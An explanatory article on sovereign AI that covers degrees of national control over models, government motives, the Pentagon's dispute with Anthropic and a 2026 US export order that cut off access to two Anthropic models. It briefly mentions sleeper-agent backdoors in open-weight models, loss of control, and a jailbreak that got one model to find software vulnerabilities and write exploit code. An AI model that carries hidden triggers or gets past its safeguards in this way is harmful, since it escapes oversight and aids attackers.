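# Sovereign AI: why governments lobby for, fund and compete to build their own models

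## What is sovereign AI, and what would a government have to own?

Sovereign AI is artificial intelligence that a state can develop, run, change and switch off without permission from another state or a foreign company. The term spread from about 2023, as governments from Singapore to France began paying for their own AI models and computing centres. No state fully meets this definition. Brookings (2026), the Washington policy institute, argues that no country can separate entirely from the research networks, supply chains and data that AI depends on. Sovereignty is therefore a matter of degree and depends on which parts of the system a government controls and which parts someone abroad could take away.

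### How a model is made and run

Most national programmes focus on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To train one, developers start with a network of millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and feed it text split into short pieces, called tokens. The network predicts each next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly better. Further training on example answers and human ratings turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file and enough chips can run the model, a step called inference.

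Training and inference both use compute, meaning chips and processing time. Engineers often measure it in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and a common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token. The first version of SEA-LION, a family of models that Singapore's government funds for Southeast Asian languages, had up to 7 billion weights and trained on 980 billion tokens (Chavez, 2024, *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*). By that rule, training the 7-billion-weight model took about 4 × 10²² FLOP. The largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international review of the evidence. That is more than two thousand times the SEA-LION figure. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier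 models.

### The AI stack

Weights are useless without the layers beneath them, which together with the products on top make up the AI stack.

Energy is the bottom layer. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute report by Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026), cites a projection that data centres will use around 3 per cent of the world's electricity by 2030. Chips use the electricity to perform calculations. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the American company Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Data centres house, cool and connect the chips, and cloud companies rent out time on them. Song and colleagues count only 32 countries that host data centres built for AI.

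The data layer is the material a model learns from. English makes up nearly half of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, while Arabic makes up less than 1 per cent. The model layer is the weights. Applications use the model for particular tasks, such as running a tax office's help line or reading hospital scans, and Song and colleagues expect them to produce most of the economic and public value.

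### Five degrees of sovereignty

A government can stop at any of five points between buying a service and building at the frontier.

| Degree | What the government holds | What a foreign supplier could still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Assured access to a foreign model | A contract or treaty that promises service | The entire service, new versions, particular functions, the agreed price |
| A foreign model hosted at home | Local data and a data centre on its own soil | Licence keys, updates, maintenance, replacement chips, and the weights if the supplier keeps them locked |
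| A foreign open-weight model adapted at home | A lasting copy of the weights, which it can retrain | The next version, the original training data and methods, chips |
| A national model trained from scratch | The weights, the choice of data and the training method | Chips, rented cloud time, software tools |
| A national frontier model | All of that at the leading edge, with the data centres to match | Advanced chips, memory, and the equipment for making them |

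Assured access gives a state only a promise. Australia's national science agency, which Chavez quotes, worried that foreign models could be "made too costly, inaccessible or abruptly changed in some way".

Hosting a model domestically removes less of this exposure than it appears to. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI markets "sovereign LLM infrastructure" to foreign governments, which then run Chinese models on local hardware but still depend on Chinese technology. The United States makes a similar offer. According to CSET's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, Washington gives partners control over how they deploy American technology, but many of them want to rely less on American systems. Song and colleagues call such products "sovereignty as a service" and warn that they can deepen dependency. A customer's independence depends largely on whether the contract leaves it able to restart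 the model without the supplier's engineers.

An open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, passes that test. Taiwan built its TAIDE model for $7.4 million by retraining Meta's Llama on local text, and Singapore based later versions of SEA-LION on Llama and Google's Gemma. Meta cannot recall a file already on a Taiwanese server. If it stopped publishing new models, Taiwan's copy would gradually become outdated. A less obvious weakness is that a government adapting an open-weight model did not see the original training. Song and colleagues mention the risk of "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions.

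Training a model from scratch closes that gap, but the state may still depend on foreign hardware. The United Arab Emirates trained its Falcon models from scratch, but on Amazon's cloud and Nvidia's chips. Japan's Fugaku-LLM is the exception in Chavez's list, because it was trained on a Japanese supercomputer with Fujitsu processors. A state can therefore rank high on the scale for its model and low for its compute. Song and colleagues allow for this by asking whether a government controls, steers or depends on others at each layer, and they insist that these postures do not form an ordered scale.

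Even the United States and China, the two countries with frontier developers, are vulnerable to their suppliers. American companies need TSMC to make their AI chips. China faces American export controls, which are laws that restrict the supply of a technology to foreigners. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

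All seven national projects in Chavez's list publish their weights or intend to, even though a government that does so gives up control over who can run its model. Chavez says they do this because open release spreads the national language, wins influence abroad, and gives users a substitute if foreign services disappear.

### Two frameworks and where they disagree

Governments' stated goals for sovereign AI range from protecting culture to economic growth, as the Atlantic Council notes, and definitions vary with those goals. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asks why a state wants sovereign AI and which layers of the stack it builds at home. The motives it lists are national interest, technological sovereignty (control over data and infrastructure) and soft power. It adds talent, capital, research, governance and security to the layers, and thinks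 policy debates neglect some of these. CSET calls each country's resulting profile "partial sovereignty". France, for instance, supports its own developer, Mistral, and is gaining data centres, but still uses foreign chips.

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, turn the profile into a number. The two work at the consultancy Accenture and wrote this preprint in a personal capacity. They name four pillars: data (D), compute (C), models (M) and norms (N), the last meaning how far a system carries local languages, values and priorities. Each pillar scores between 0 and 1, and sovereignty is their weighted sum:

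S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N

The weights in this formula represent a government's priorities and add up to one. Spending raises each score with diminishing returns, and the model score gets a bonus, θDC, when data and compute are both strong. The resulting budgeting rule is to spend on each pillar until the next rupee would add the same amount of sovereignty on any of the four.

The frameworks disagree about openness. CSET describes a spectrum from a closed, wholly domestic stack to a fully open one, so more of one means less of the other. Singh and Sengupta treat openness as a separate variable, with benefits that level off and risks that grow in proportion to it. This fits Taiwan's case better, since borrowing Llama tied Taiwan more closely to foreign research and also gave it a model it could run alone. The frameworks also differ on values. For Singh and Sengupta, a model that ignores local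 norms makes a country less sovereign, whereas CSET treats values mainly as something states project abroad for influence.

Assessments of India's AI sovereignty vary with what they measure. CSET finds that India has control in data and language models but depends on others for chips and cloud services. Singh and Sengupta find that it has footholds in data and compute but is weak in models. They may differ partly because CSET wrote some months later, but the main reason seems to be that they count different things. Singh and Sengupta credit India with the thousands of processors its government is buying, while CSET looks at who makes the processors and who runs the cloud.

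CSET's profile is the safer guide to what a supplier could withhold, because a weighted sum lets strength in one pillar make up for absence in another. With equal weights, a country that scored 1 on data, models and norms and 0 on compute would reach 0.75, even though it could not run its model. Singh and Sengupta also conclude that "managed interdependence" usually beats both isolation and full openness. That conclusion rests on judgement, because their formula allows either extreme, depending on the benefits and risks of openness, which they don't measure for any country.

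### From "AI nationalism" to sovereign AI

The policy predates the term "sovereign AI". In *AI Nationalism* (2018), the British technology investor Ian Hogarth predicted that progress in machine learning would push states into an arms race and lead them to protect national champions, the private companies that a government favours as its country's own developers. He listed nine things a state could do, ranging from funding university research and becoming a major customer of domestic firms to blocking foreign takeovers and nationalising companies. He expected states to use the more forceful measures more often. His main example was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought for £400 million in 2014, and he asked whether Britain should have blocked the sale or should even reverse it. But he called nationalism "a dangerous path" and hoped that AI would eventually become a global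 public good.

The first national plans were already appearing. South Korea announced $863 million for AI research in 2016, partly because DeepMind's AlphaGo program had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. In 2017 China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. France promised €1.5 billion in March 2018, and Britain promised £600 million a month later. By April 2019, Canada and India also had strategies (New Statesman, 2019).

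OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 shifted attention to language models and the machines that train them. Chavez describes sovereign AI as an offshoot of digital sovereignty, an older European concern with data protection and American cloud companies. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, has promoted the term "sovereign AI" since at least 2023.

In 2018, when the leading companies' compute bills ran to hundreds of millions of dollars, Hogarth reasoned that Germany, Singapore, Britain or Canada could in theory match them. That assumption looks outdated now that Song and colleagues put the cost of a state-of-the-art model in the billions, more than most countries can afford.

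Computing capacity is concentrated in very few places. The most often quoted figures, which give the United States 75 per cent of the world's AI compute and China 15 per cent, come from a count of large computing clusters as of May 2025 by Epoch AI, a research group. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives them only as shares of the clusters in its dataset, and the Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that such figures for China are lower bounds. In October 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate based on customs records instead, which put 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

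AI compute can be counted by who owns the chips as well as by where they are. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, including chips located outside the United States. An American company may therefore own and control a data centre in another country.

### Legal control and behavioural control

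Nearly every action on Hogarth's list changes who owns or commands an AI system, which does not determine how the system behaves. Legal control is the power of a state or an owner to decide who may run, change or shut down a system. Behavioural control means that the system stays within what its operators intend and allow.

An institution can have the right to change or withdraw a model and still get answers it doesn't want. In 2023 Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, released a test version of its own language model for traditional Chinese. When asked for the date of National Day, the model gave 1 October, which is China's. The developers blamed unexpected uses and the tendency of language models to make things up. Chavez thinks training data from China probably made the problem worse.

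Errors like this come from how models are trained. Developers choose the data and the scoring, but the training procedure sets the weights, and an owner can read every weight without knowing how the model will handle an unfamiliar request. The International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, describes general-purpose models' behaviour as often difficult to predict, "even for developers".

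Each step up the five degrees tends to add legal control, but it could either strengthen or weaken behavioural control. A government that holds the weights can test and retrain a model in ways a customer cannot, but it also takes over the monitoring a foreign developer used to do. Singh and Sengupta note that updates, user feedback and links to outside services can change a model's behaviour after release, and they find that India has no coordinated approach to managing these changes.

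The most extreme case is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and people cannot readily correct it. A legal right to shut the system down would then help only if operators noticed in time and could reach every running copy. Debates about sovereignty seldom address this risk. In many middle powers (states with real resources but no frontier developer), they centre on dependency and market concentration, and Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that rogue AI agents have not been central to them.

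## Why do governments want their own models?

Governments give six main reasons for wanting their own models: military and intelligence use, economic gain, language and culture, legal authority over data, status, and bargaining power. Most national strategies mix several of these, which makes it hard to tell what a programme is really for. The reasons also require different degrees of sovereignty. A culture ministry that wants a chatbot fluent in Icelandic needs much less than an intelligence agency that wants to keep its queries secret from outsiders.

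### Military and intelligence use

The military argument is that a state should hold a model's weights itself, on hardware it controls, because its armed forces will depend on the model. Officers will use AI to plan operations and sift intelligence, so people could die if a model fails or refuses at the wrong moment. Much of the data is secret, so the model has to run on machines that outsiders cannot reach. Anyone who can switch off or alter the model can also block an operation that relies on it.

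France is a middle power that reasons this way. In 2024 its armed forces ministry set up a defence AI agency and ordered a classified supercomputer with no internet connection, to process secret data without exposing it to outsiders. The ministry later signed a framework agreement to use Mistral's models on French infrastructure. France still relied on a foreign supplier for the supercomputer, which came from a consortium of the French company Orange and the American manufacturer Hewlett Packard Enterprise.

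The United States wants the same assurance, even from American companies. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told national security agencies to make sure that no company or adversary could, without the government's knowledge and approval, "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that missions depend on. He issued it in June, four months after the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models.

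### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute was over usage policies, which list what a vendor's customers may not do with its model. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth set out an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services.

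Anthropic already supplied Claude to the US government's classified networks, and says it was the first frontier developer to do so. But it refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Its chief executive explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). Amodei argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. He thought autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to power them.

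Amodei said officials threatened both to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to force it to remove the safeguards by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry. He called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

The next day, 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, barred defence contractors from any commercial activity with it, and allowed six months to switch to another provider. He wrote that American forces would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

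Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes, and the courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures and, in August, ruled the designation unlawful. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the evidence for the government's actions "slim." She also pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

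The federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from doing national security work. The majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

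The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it on defence work, but other federal agencies may still buy it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

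Whichever side wins, the case has shown how much a vendor can limit a customer through the contract, through refusals trained into the weights, and through its power to update or withdraw the service. An "any lawful use" clause removes only the contractual limits. A government that holds the weights can retrain the model to drop the refusals and can decline updates it doesn't like. So even the United States, home to most of the leading developers, has a reason to want models it fully controls. An allied government using the same American model would be subject to the same usage policy, without the Pentagon's buying power or a law for compelling the vendor.

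The Pentagon first responded by using more suppliers. On 1 May it signed agreements with seven companies to put their systems on classified networks, according to DW. They included OpenAI, Google and Reflection, a start-up that makes open models. "It's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner," said Emil Michael, the department's research and engineering chief, quoted in Breaking Defense (2026). Open models reduce that reliance further than a second vendor does, because the customer can run them on machines cut off from every outside network. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments*, a vendor's own account, describes such an arrangement with the software company Palantir for American agencies. Trump's June memorandum also permits agencies to develop AI internally where commercial products do not suit the mission.

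So secret military use needs at least the third degree of sovereignty, an open-weight model adapted and run at home. A state that fears hidden behaviour in someone else's weights would want the fourth, a model trained from scratch. The Pentagon's requirements are hard to reconcile, because Hegseth's strategy also requires the newest models within 30 days of their public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. Companies keep the weights of most of the strongest models to themselves, so unless the government owns a frontier model, the department must choose between full control of a somewhat weaker model and partial control of the best one.

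Owning the weights would not answer Amodei's point about weapons, which concerned behavioural control.

### Economic gain

Britain's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government, makes the economic case for ownership. It argues that Britain should build AI as well as use it, with national champions at critical layers of the stack, so that the country shares in the profits and has a say in how the technology develops. The reasoning is that AI will raise output across the economy but a few developers will collect much of the money, and if all of them are foreign, the profits, the tax on them and the best-paid jobs will go abroad.

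The economic argument for national models is weakest where it assumes that the developer's home country will keep most of the gain from AI. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2 per cent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Competition passed nearly all the rest to customers. If AI follows that pattern, most of the gain will go to the countries that use it well, wherever the developer has its headquarters.

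Suppose a country's firms gain 100 from a foreign model and pay 20 for it, and the supplier spends 15 on running the service. The country is 80 better off. Owning the supplier would add the supplier's profit of 5, minus the cost of building a competitive model, while raising adoption by a tenth would add 8.

Some historical evidence supports the adoption view. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have pulled ahead more by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies than by inventing them first. Germany led in several of the new science-based industries of the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the United States having more mechanical engineers who could put new machinery to use in ordinary factories.

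Workers can benefit from a model their country does not own. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), followed about 5,000 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, whose employer gave them an assistant built on an OpenAI model. The agents resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour, but much of the financial gain may have gone to their employer, a large American software company.

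Two arguments for ownership remain. Nordhaus's figure describes markets in which competitors eventually caught up, but a supplier that nobody could match might charge close to the full value of its product. And if AI replaces workers outright, firms would pay a foreign company money that they used to pay as taxable wages at home. The first argument depends on a lasting monopoly and the second on very deep automation. A government that expects neither can meet its economic aim through assured access to a good foreign model, and the money for building its own would do more if spent on training workers and helping firms adopt AI. A country can also lose some benefits of ownership and keep others. Google took DeepMind's profits, for example, but much of the company's research staff stayed in London.

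### Language and culture

When Singapore announced its national language model programme in December 2023, officials argued that most large models came from Western countries, whose values and norms differ from those of Southeast Asia. One concern is that models write other languages less well because developers train them mostly on English text. Another is that models absorb attitudes and facts from that text, so citizens who rely on them will get answers about their own history and customs that reflect outsiders' views.

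The first part is testable, and the results do not always favour the local model. *KMMLU* (Son et al., 2024) tested language models on 35,030 multiple-choice questions from original Korean exams in 45 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered about 60 per cent correctly, while HyperCLOVA X, which the Korean company Naver built for Korean users, scored about 53 per cent. The best model with published weights scored 50.5 per cent, well ahead of open models built for Korean, even though its developer had trained it mainly on English and Chinese. General ability seems to have carried over into Korean and outweighed the local models' extra training on Korean text.

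The comparison has limits. Newer models have replaced all of these. Multiple-choice questions measure knowledge and reasoning but reveal little about whether a model writes natural Korean or picks the right level of politeness. Only about a fifth of the questions required knowledge particular to Korea, such as its laws and customs, so an average over 45 subjects could hide a local model's advantage on those questions. Korean also has plenty of written text, so the results may not apply to the many languages that have little.

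Iceland, whose language has fewer than half a million speakers, tried the cheapest option. In 2023 its government worked with OpenAI to improve GPT-4's Icelandic, and volunteers rated and corrected the model's answers. This is the first degree of sovereignty, access to a foreign model, and it can be enough for fluency as long as the developer stays interested. But a government that wants to decide how a model describes a disputed border or a national holiday has to be able to retrain it. That is the third degree of sovereignty, which Taiwan has already reached with TAIDE. Neither fluency nor cultural control requires training a model from scratch, unless developers stop publishing good weights.

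### Legal authority over data

Prompts to a government chatbot may contain tax records, medical notes or draft laws. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 requires companies subject to American jurisdiction to hand over data they control when served with a valid order, even if the data is stored abroad. In response, France's "cloud at the centre" policy requires ministries to keep particularly sensitive data on commercial cloud services that are shielded from non-European law. In June 2025 a French senator asked Microsoft France's legal affairs director, Anton Carniaux, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He said under oath that he could not, but that it had not happened.

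A foreign vendor's data centre on national soil (the second degree) may therefore not be enough to protect users' data, because legal protection depends on who operates the service. A domestic operator running a downloaded open-weight model does provide that protection, because the prompts never reach the foreign developer. Training a model from scratch adds almost no further protection for users' data, but it lets a government check that the training material complied with the country's copyright and privacy law.

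### Status

South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, wants his country to become one of the world's top three AI powers. Ministers who set such targets usually reason that a high rank attracts investors, keeps engineers at home and gets the country invited to international meetings on AI rules. It also pleases voters. These effects are plausible but hard to measure, because countries with strong AI companies tend to have capital and engineers already.

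An adapted Llama may be enough for a government concerned with language or data protection, but not for one seeking status, because the model still carries an American company's name. Status requires at least a model trained from scratch, and a government that wants to claim a place among the leaders needs one near the frontier. South Korea made training from scratch a rule in its competition to build a national model, and in January 2026 the science ministry eliminated Naver because its entry reused components that the Chinese company Alibaba had trained. Besides status, the rule may reflect worries about security or a wish to build up Korean expertise. Fear of losing access to the components does not explain it well, because Alibaba had published them and could not have taken back Naver's copy.

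### Bargaining power

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said his country was working with other democracies on AI so that they would not be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the giant cloud companies). He worried that a country with no alternative has to accept whatever terms it is offered.

A national model can limit what a foreign supplier is able to demand. If a foreign service is worth V to a country and the country's own fallback is worth F, the most the supplier can extract, in money or political concessions, is V − F. If V is 100 and F is 60, that maximum is 40. Raising F to 80 reduces it to 20. The national model can therefore justify its cost even if hardly anyone uses it, so low usage is a poor test of whether such a programme has failed.

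The fallback does not have to match the best models, so an adapted open-weight model can meet much of the need. But it must work when relations with the United States are at their worst, and a model that runs on rented American cloud computers gives a government little leverage over Washington. A government may also want something to bargain with, such as a model that others want to use or a place in the chip supply chain. The Pentagon likewise sought alternatives at home when it signed up seven suppliers after a dispute with one.

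### What the spending suggests

Governments tend to cite all six motives in speeches, so what they buy is better evidence of their priorities. Taiwan's $7.4 million for TAIDE fits the language motive, and governments that spend many times more must have other motives as well. France's classified supercomputer fits secrecy. South Korea's insistence on training from scratch fits status and independence better than it fits the economic motive, since the origin of a component would hardly matter economically if the product sold.

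Most of the projects Chavez lists release their models openly. Open release suits a government that wants cultural reach or prestige, but makes little sense for one that wants a secret military advantage. A government can still release one version and keep a separate one for its armed forces.

A government's motives are harder to infer from its chip purchases. India has bought thousands of processors, which could be used for start-ups, language models or the armed forces, or to strengthen its negotiating position, and a minister can give any of these as the reason. The Pentagon has so far mostly bought access to models built by others. It wants control over them, but its 30-day rule suggests that it will not give up much capability to get it.

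Language and data protection explain the modest programmes, since a government can meet both needs by adapting an open-weight model. The expensive programmes make most sense as insurance against a supplier country cutting off access, combined with industrial ambition and some national pride. How much a government should pay for this insurance depends on how likely a cutoff is and whether a national model would still run after one.

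## Can a supplier country cut off access, and has it done so?

In June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two frontier models, and that evening the company switched them off for every customer, including Americans. General access returned on 1 July. National Law Review describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

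### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both are built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and block those that look like hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its scheme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

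The order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute to see when it would stop working. At 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the order arrived, he got an error message telling him to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model.

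The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Administration officials said that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks (S&P Global (2026)).

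Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only what attackers could get elsewhere. In its tests, weaker models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to do it through a transparent process set out in law. It also argued that if officials recalled models over flaws this small, developers could hardly release new ones.

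These are the company's own tests, and it had a lot of money at stake. But Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the safeguards from before and after the repair and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is right, either the danger was small or the government knew something it has not disclosed. Fortune (2026) suggested a third possibility, that the order had more to do with Anthropic than with foreigners. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Trump had called it "out-of-control". If so, foreign customers lost access because of a domestic dispute.

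The government backed down in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time". On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

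Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. It promised government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and compute for joint research. These published commitments include no guarantees for foreign customers.

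### Why users inside the United States lost access

Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains this rule, known as the "deemed export" rule. The order therefore covered a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco as well as one in Paris. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply immediately only by cutting off everyone.

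The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Commerce imposed it through an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. One of the two provisions it cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order applied to foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented. The firm also cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the export-control bureau said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Ten days before Commerce acted, the White House had issued an executive order that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

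Commerce's best defence may be that access to a model's answers could amount to access to the technology, because a developer can send the model huge numbers of questions and train a new model on the answers, a technique called distillation. According to Harvard Law Review, this is unconvincing because under the same rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

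A weak legal basis for a cutoff does little to protect foreign governments, because a company can switch off a model in hours and a lawsuit takes months. Kessler told the House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. He added that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

Commerce's reasoning could also apply to cloud computing. If answering a foreigner's prompt is an export, renting a foreigner time on an American server might be one too, and Mayer Brown warns that the bureau could extend its authority this way. A government that trained its own model but runs it on an American company's cloud would then be exposed to the same kind of order, while one that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware would not.

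### Earlier restrictions

Even before June, governments had reason to worry about losing access. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped how many advanced chips American companies could sell to particular countries. The Trump administration dropped it that May, saying it had "stifled American innovation", but American controls on chip sales to China remained. A country that can no longer buy chips keeps the ones it has and falls behind over several years, whereas Fable 5's users lost the model in an evening.

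Anthropic chose the next restriction itself. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Mythos Preview, an earlier model that it considered too good at hacking to release publicly, and offered it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. Many foreign governments and the EU's institutions struggled to get access, according to Antena 3's *După blocarea Mythos, Anthropic a oprit accesul la un nou model AI*, a Romanian report drawing on Politico. Reports conflict on whether India had access. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* reported in June that Anthropic was still discussing access with a handful of Indian organisations, while The Wire cited a report that India already had it.

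On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, another American developer announced that it would release its new models first to a "small group of trusted partners". It said that the government had requested this and that it had told officials who the partners were. It called the arrangement a short-term step and expected a broader release within weeks. Mayer Brown quotes the announcement without naming the company, but it was almost certainly OpenAI, which began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 in late June. Axios reported at the time that an OpenAI model had been through government reviews that the company called unsustainable.

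### What other governments said and did

On 14 June, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded that such measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission also saw the episode as further evidence that Europe needs more technological sovereignty.

Carney was milder about the Americans, saying the same day that "nobody has done anything wrong in the situation." But he said countries would be doing something wrong if they failed to "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma (2026), in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*).

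The order then overshadowed the AI discussions at the G7 summit in Evian, France. President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that Washington recognised the dangers of frontier models, but described its reaction as "strictly nationalist". He urged the United States to share its best models and warned that American companies could lose value if they turned access off like a light switch, according to WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026). He also explored deploying the models through "trusted partners". India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked for access too, arguing in remarks published by the Embassy of India, Kathmandu, that democratic countries need such models to defend their critical infrastructure.

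So only some of these leaders were arguing for national models. A reliable promise of American service, the first degree of sovereignty, would meet Modi's request. Carney wanted more suppliers, and a Canadian model is only one way to get them.

Few programmes can be traced to the episode. Macron made the clearest link at the summit, where he said France would increase funding for its own AI industry so that it would not be left behind if international cooperation broke down. On 7 July the Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI that called for "sovereign general-purpose frontier AI capabilities". The Commission warned that Europe would otherwise remain a vulnerable user of systems "that others can suddenly switch off", as quoted in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026). The wording closely fits the June order, but the quoted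 passages do not mention it.

Other programmes came too early for the order to have caused them, though it was a useful example for them afterwards. Canada launched its $2.3 billion AI strategy, which includes a national supercomputer, on 4 June (The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*). The Commission had already proposed its Cloud and AI Development Act, according to Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026).

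### How much users lost, and how European firms reacted

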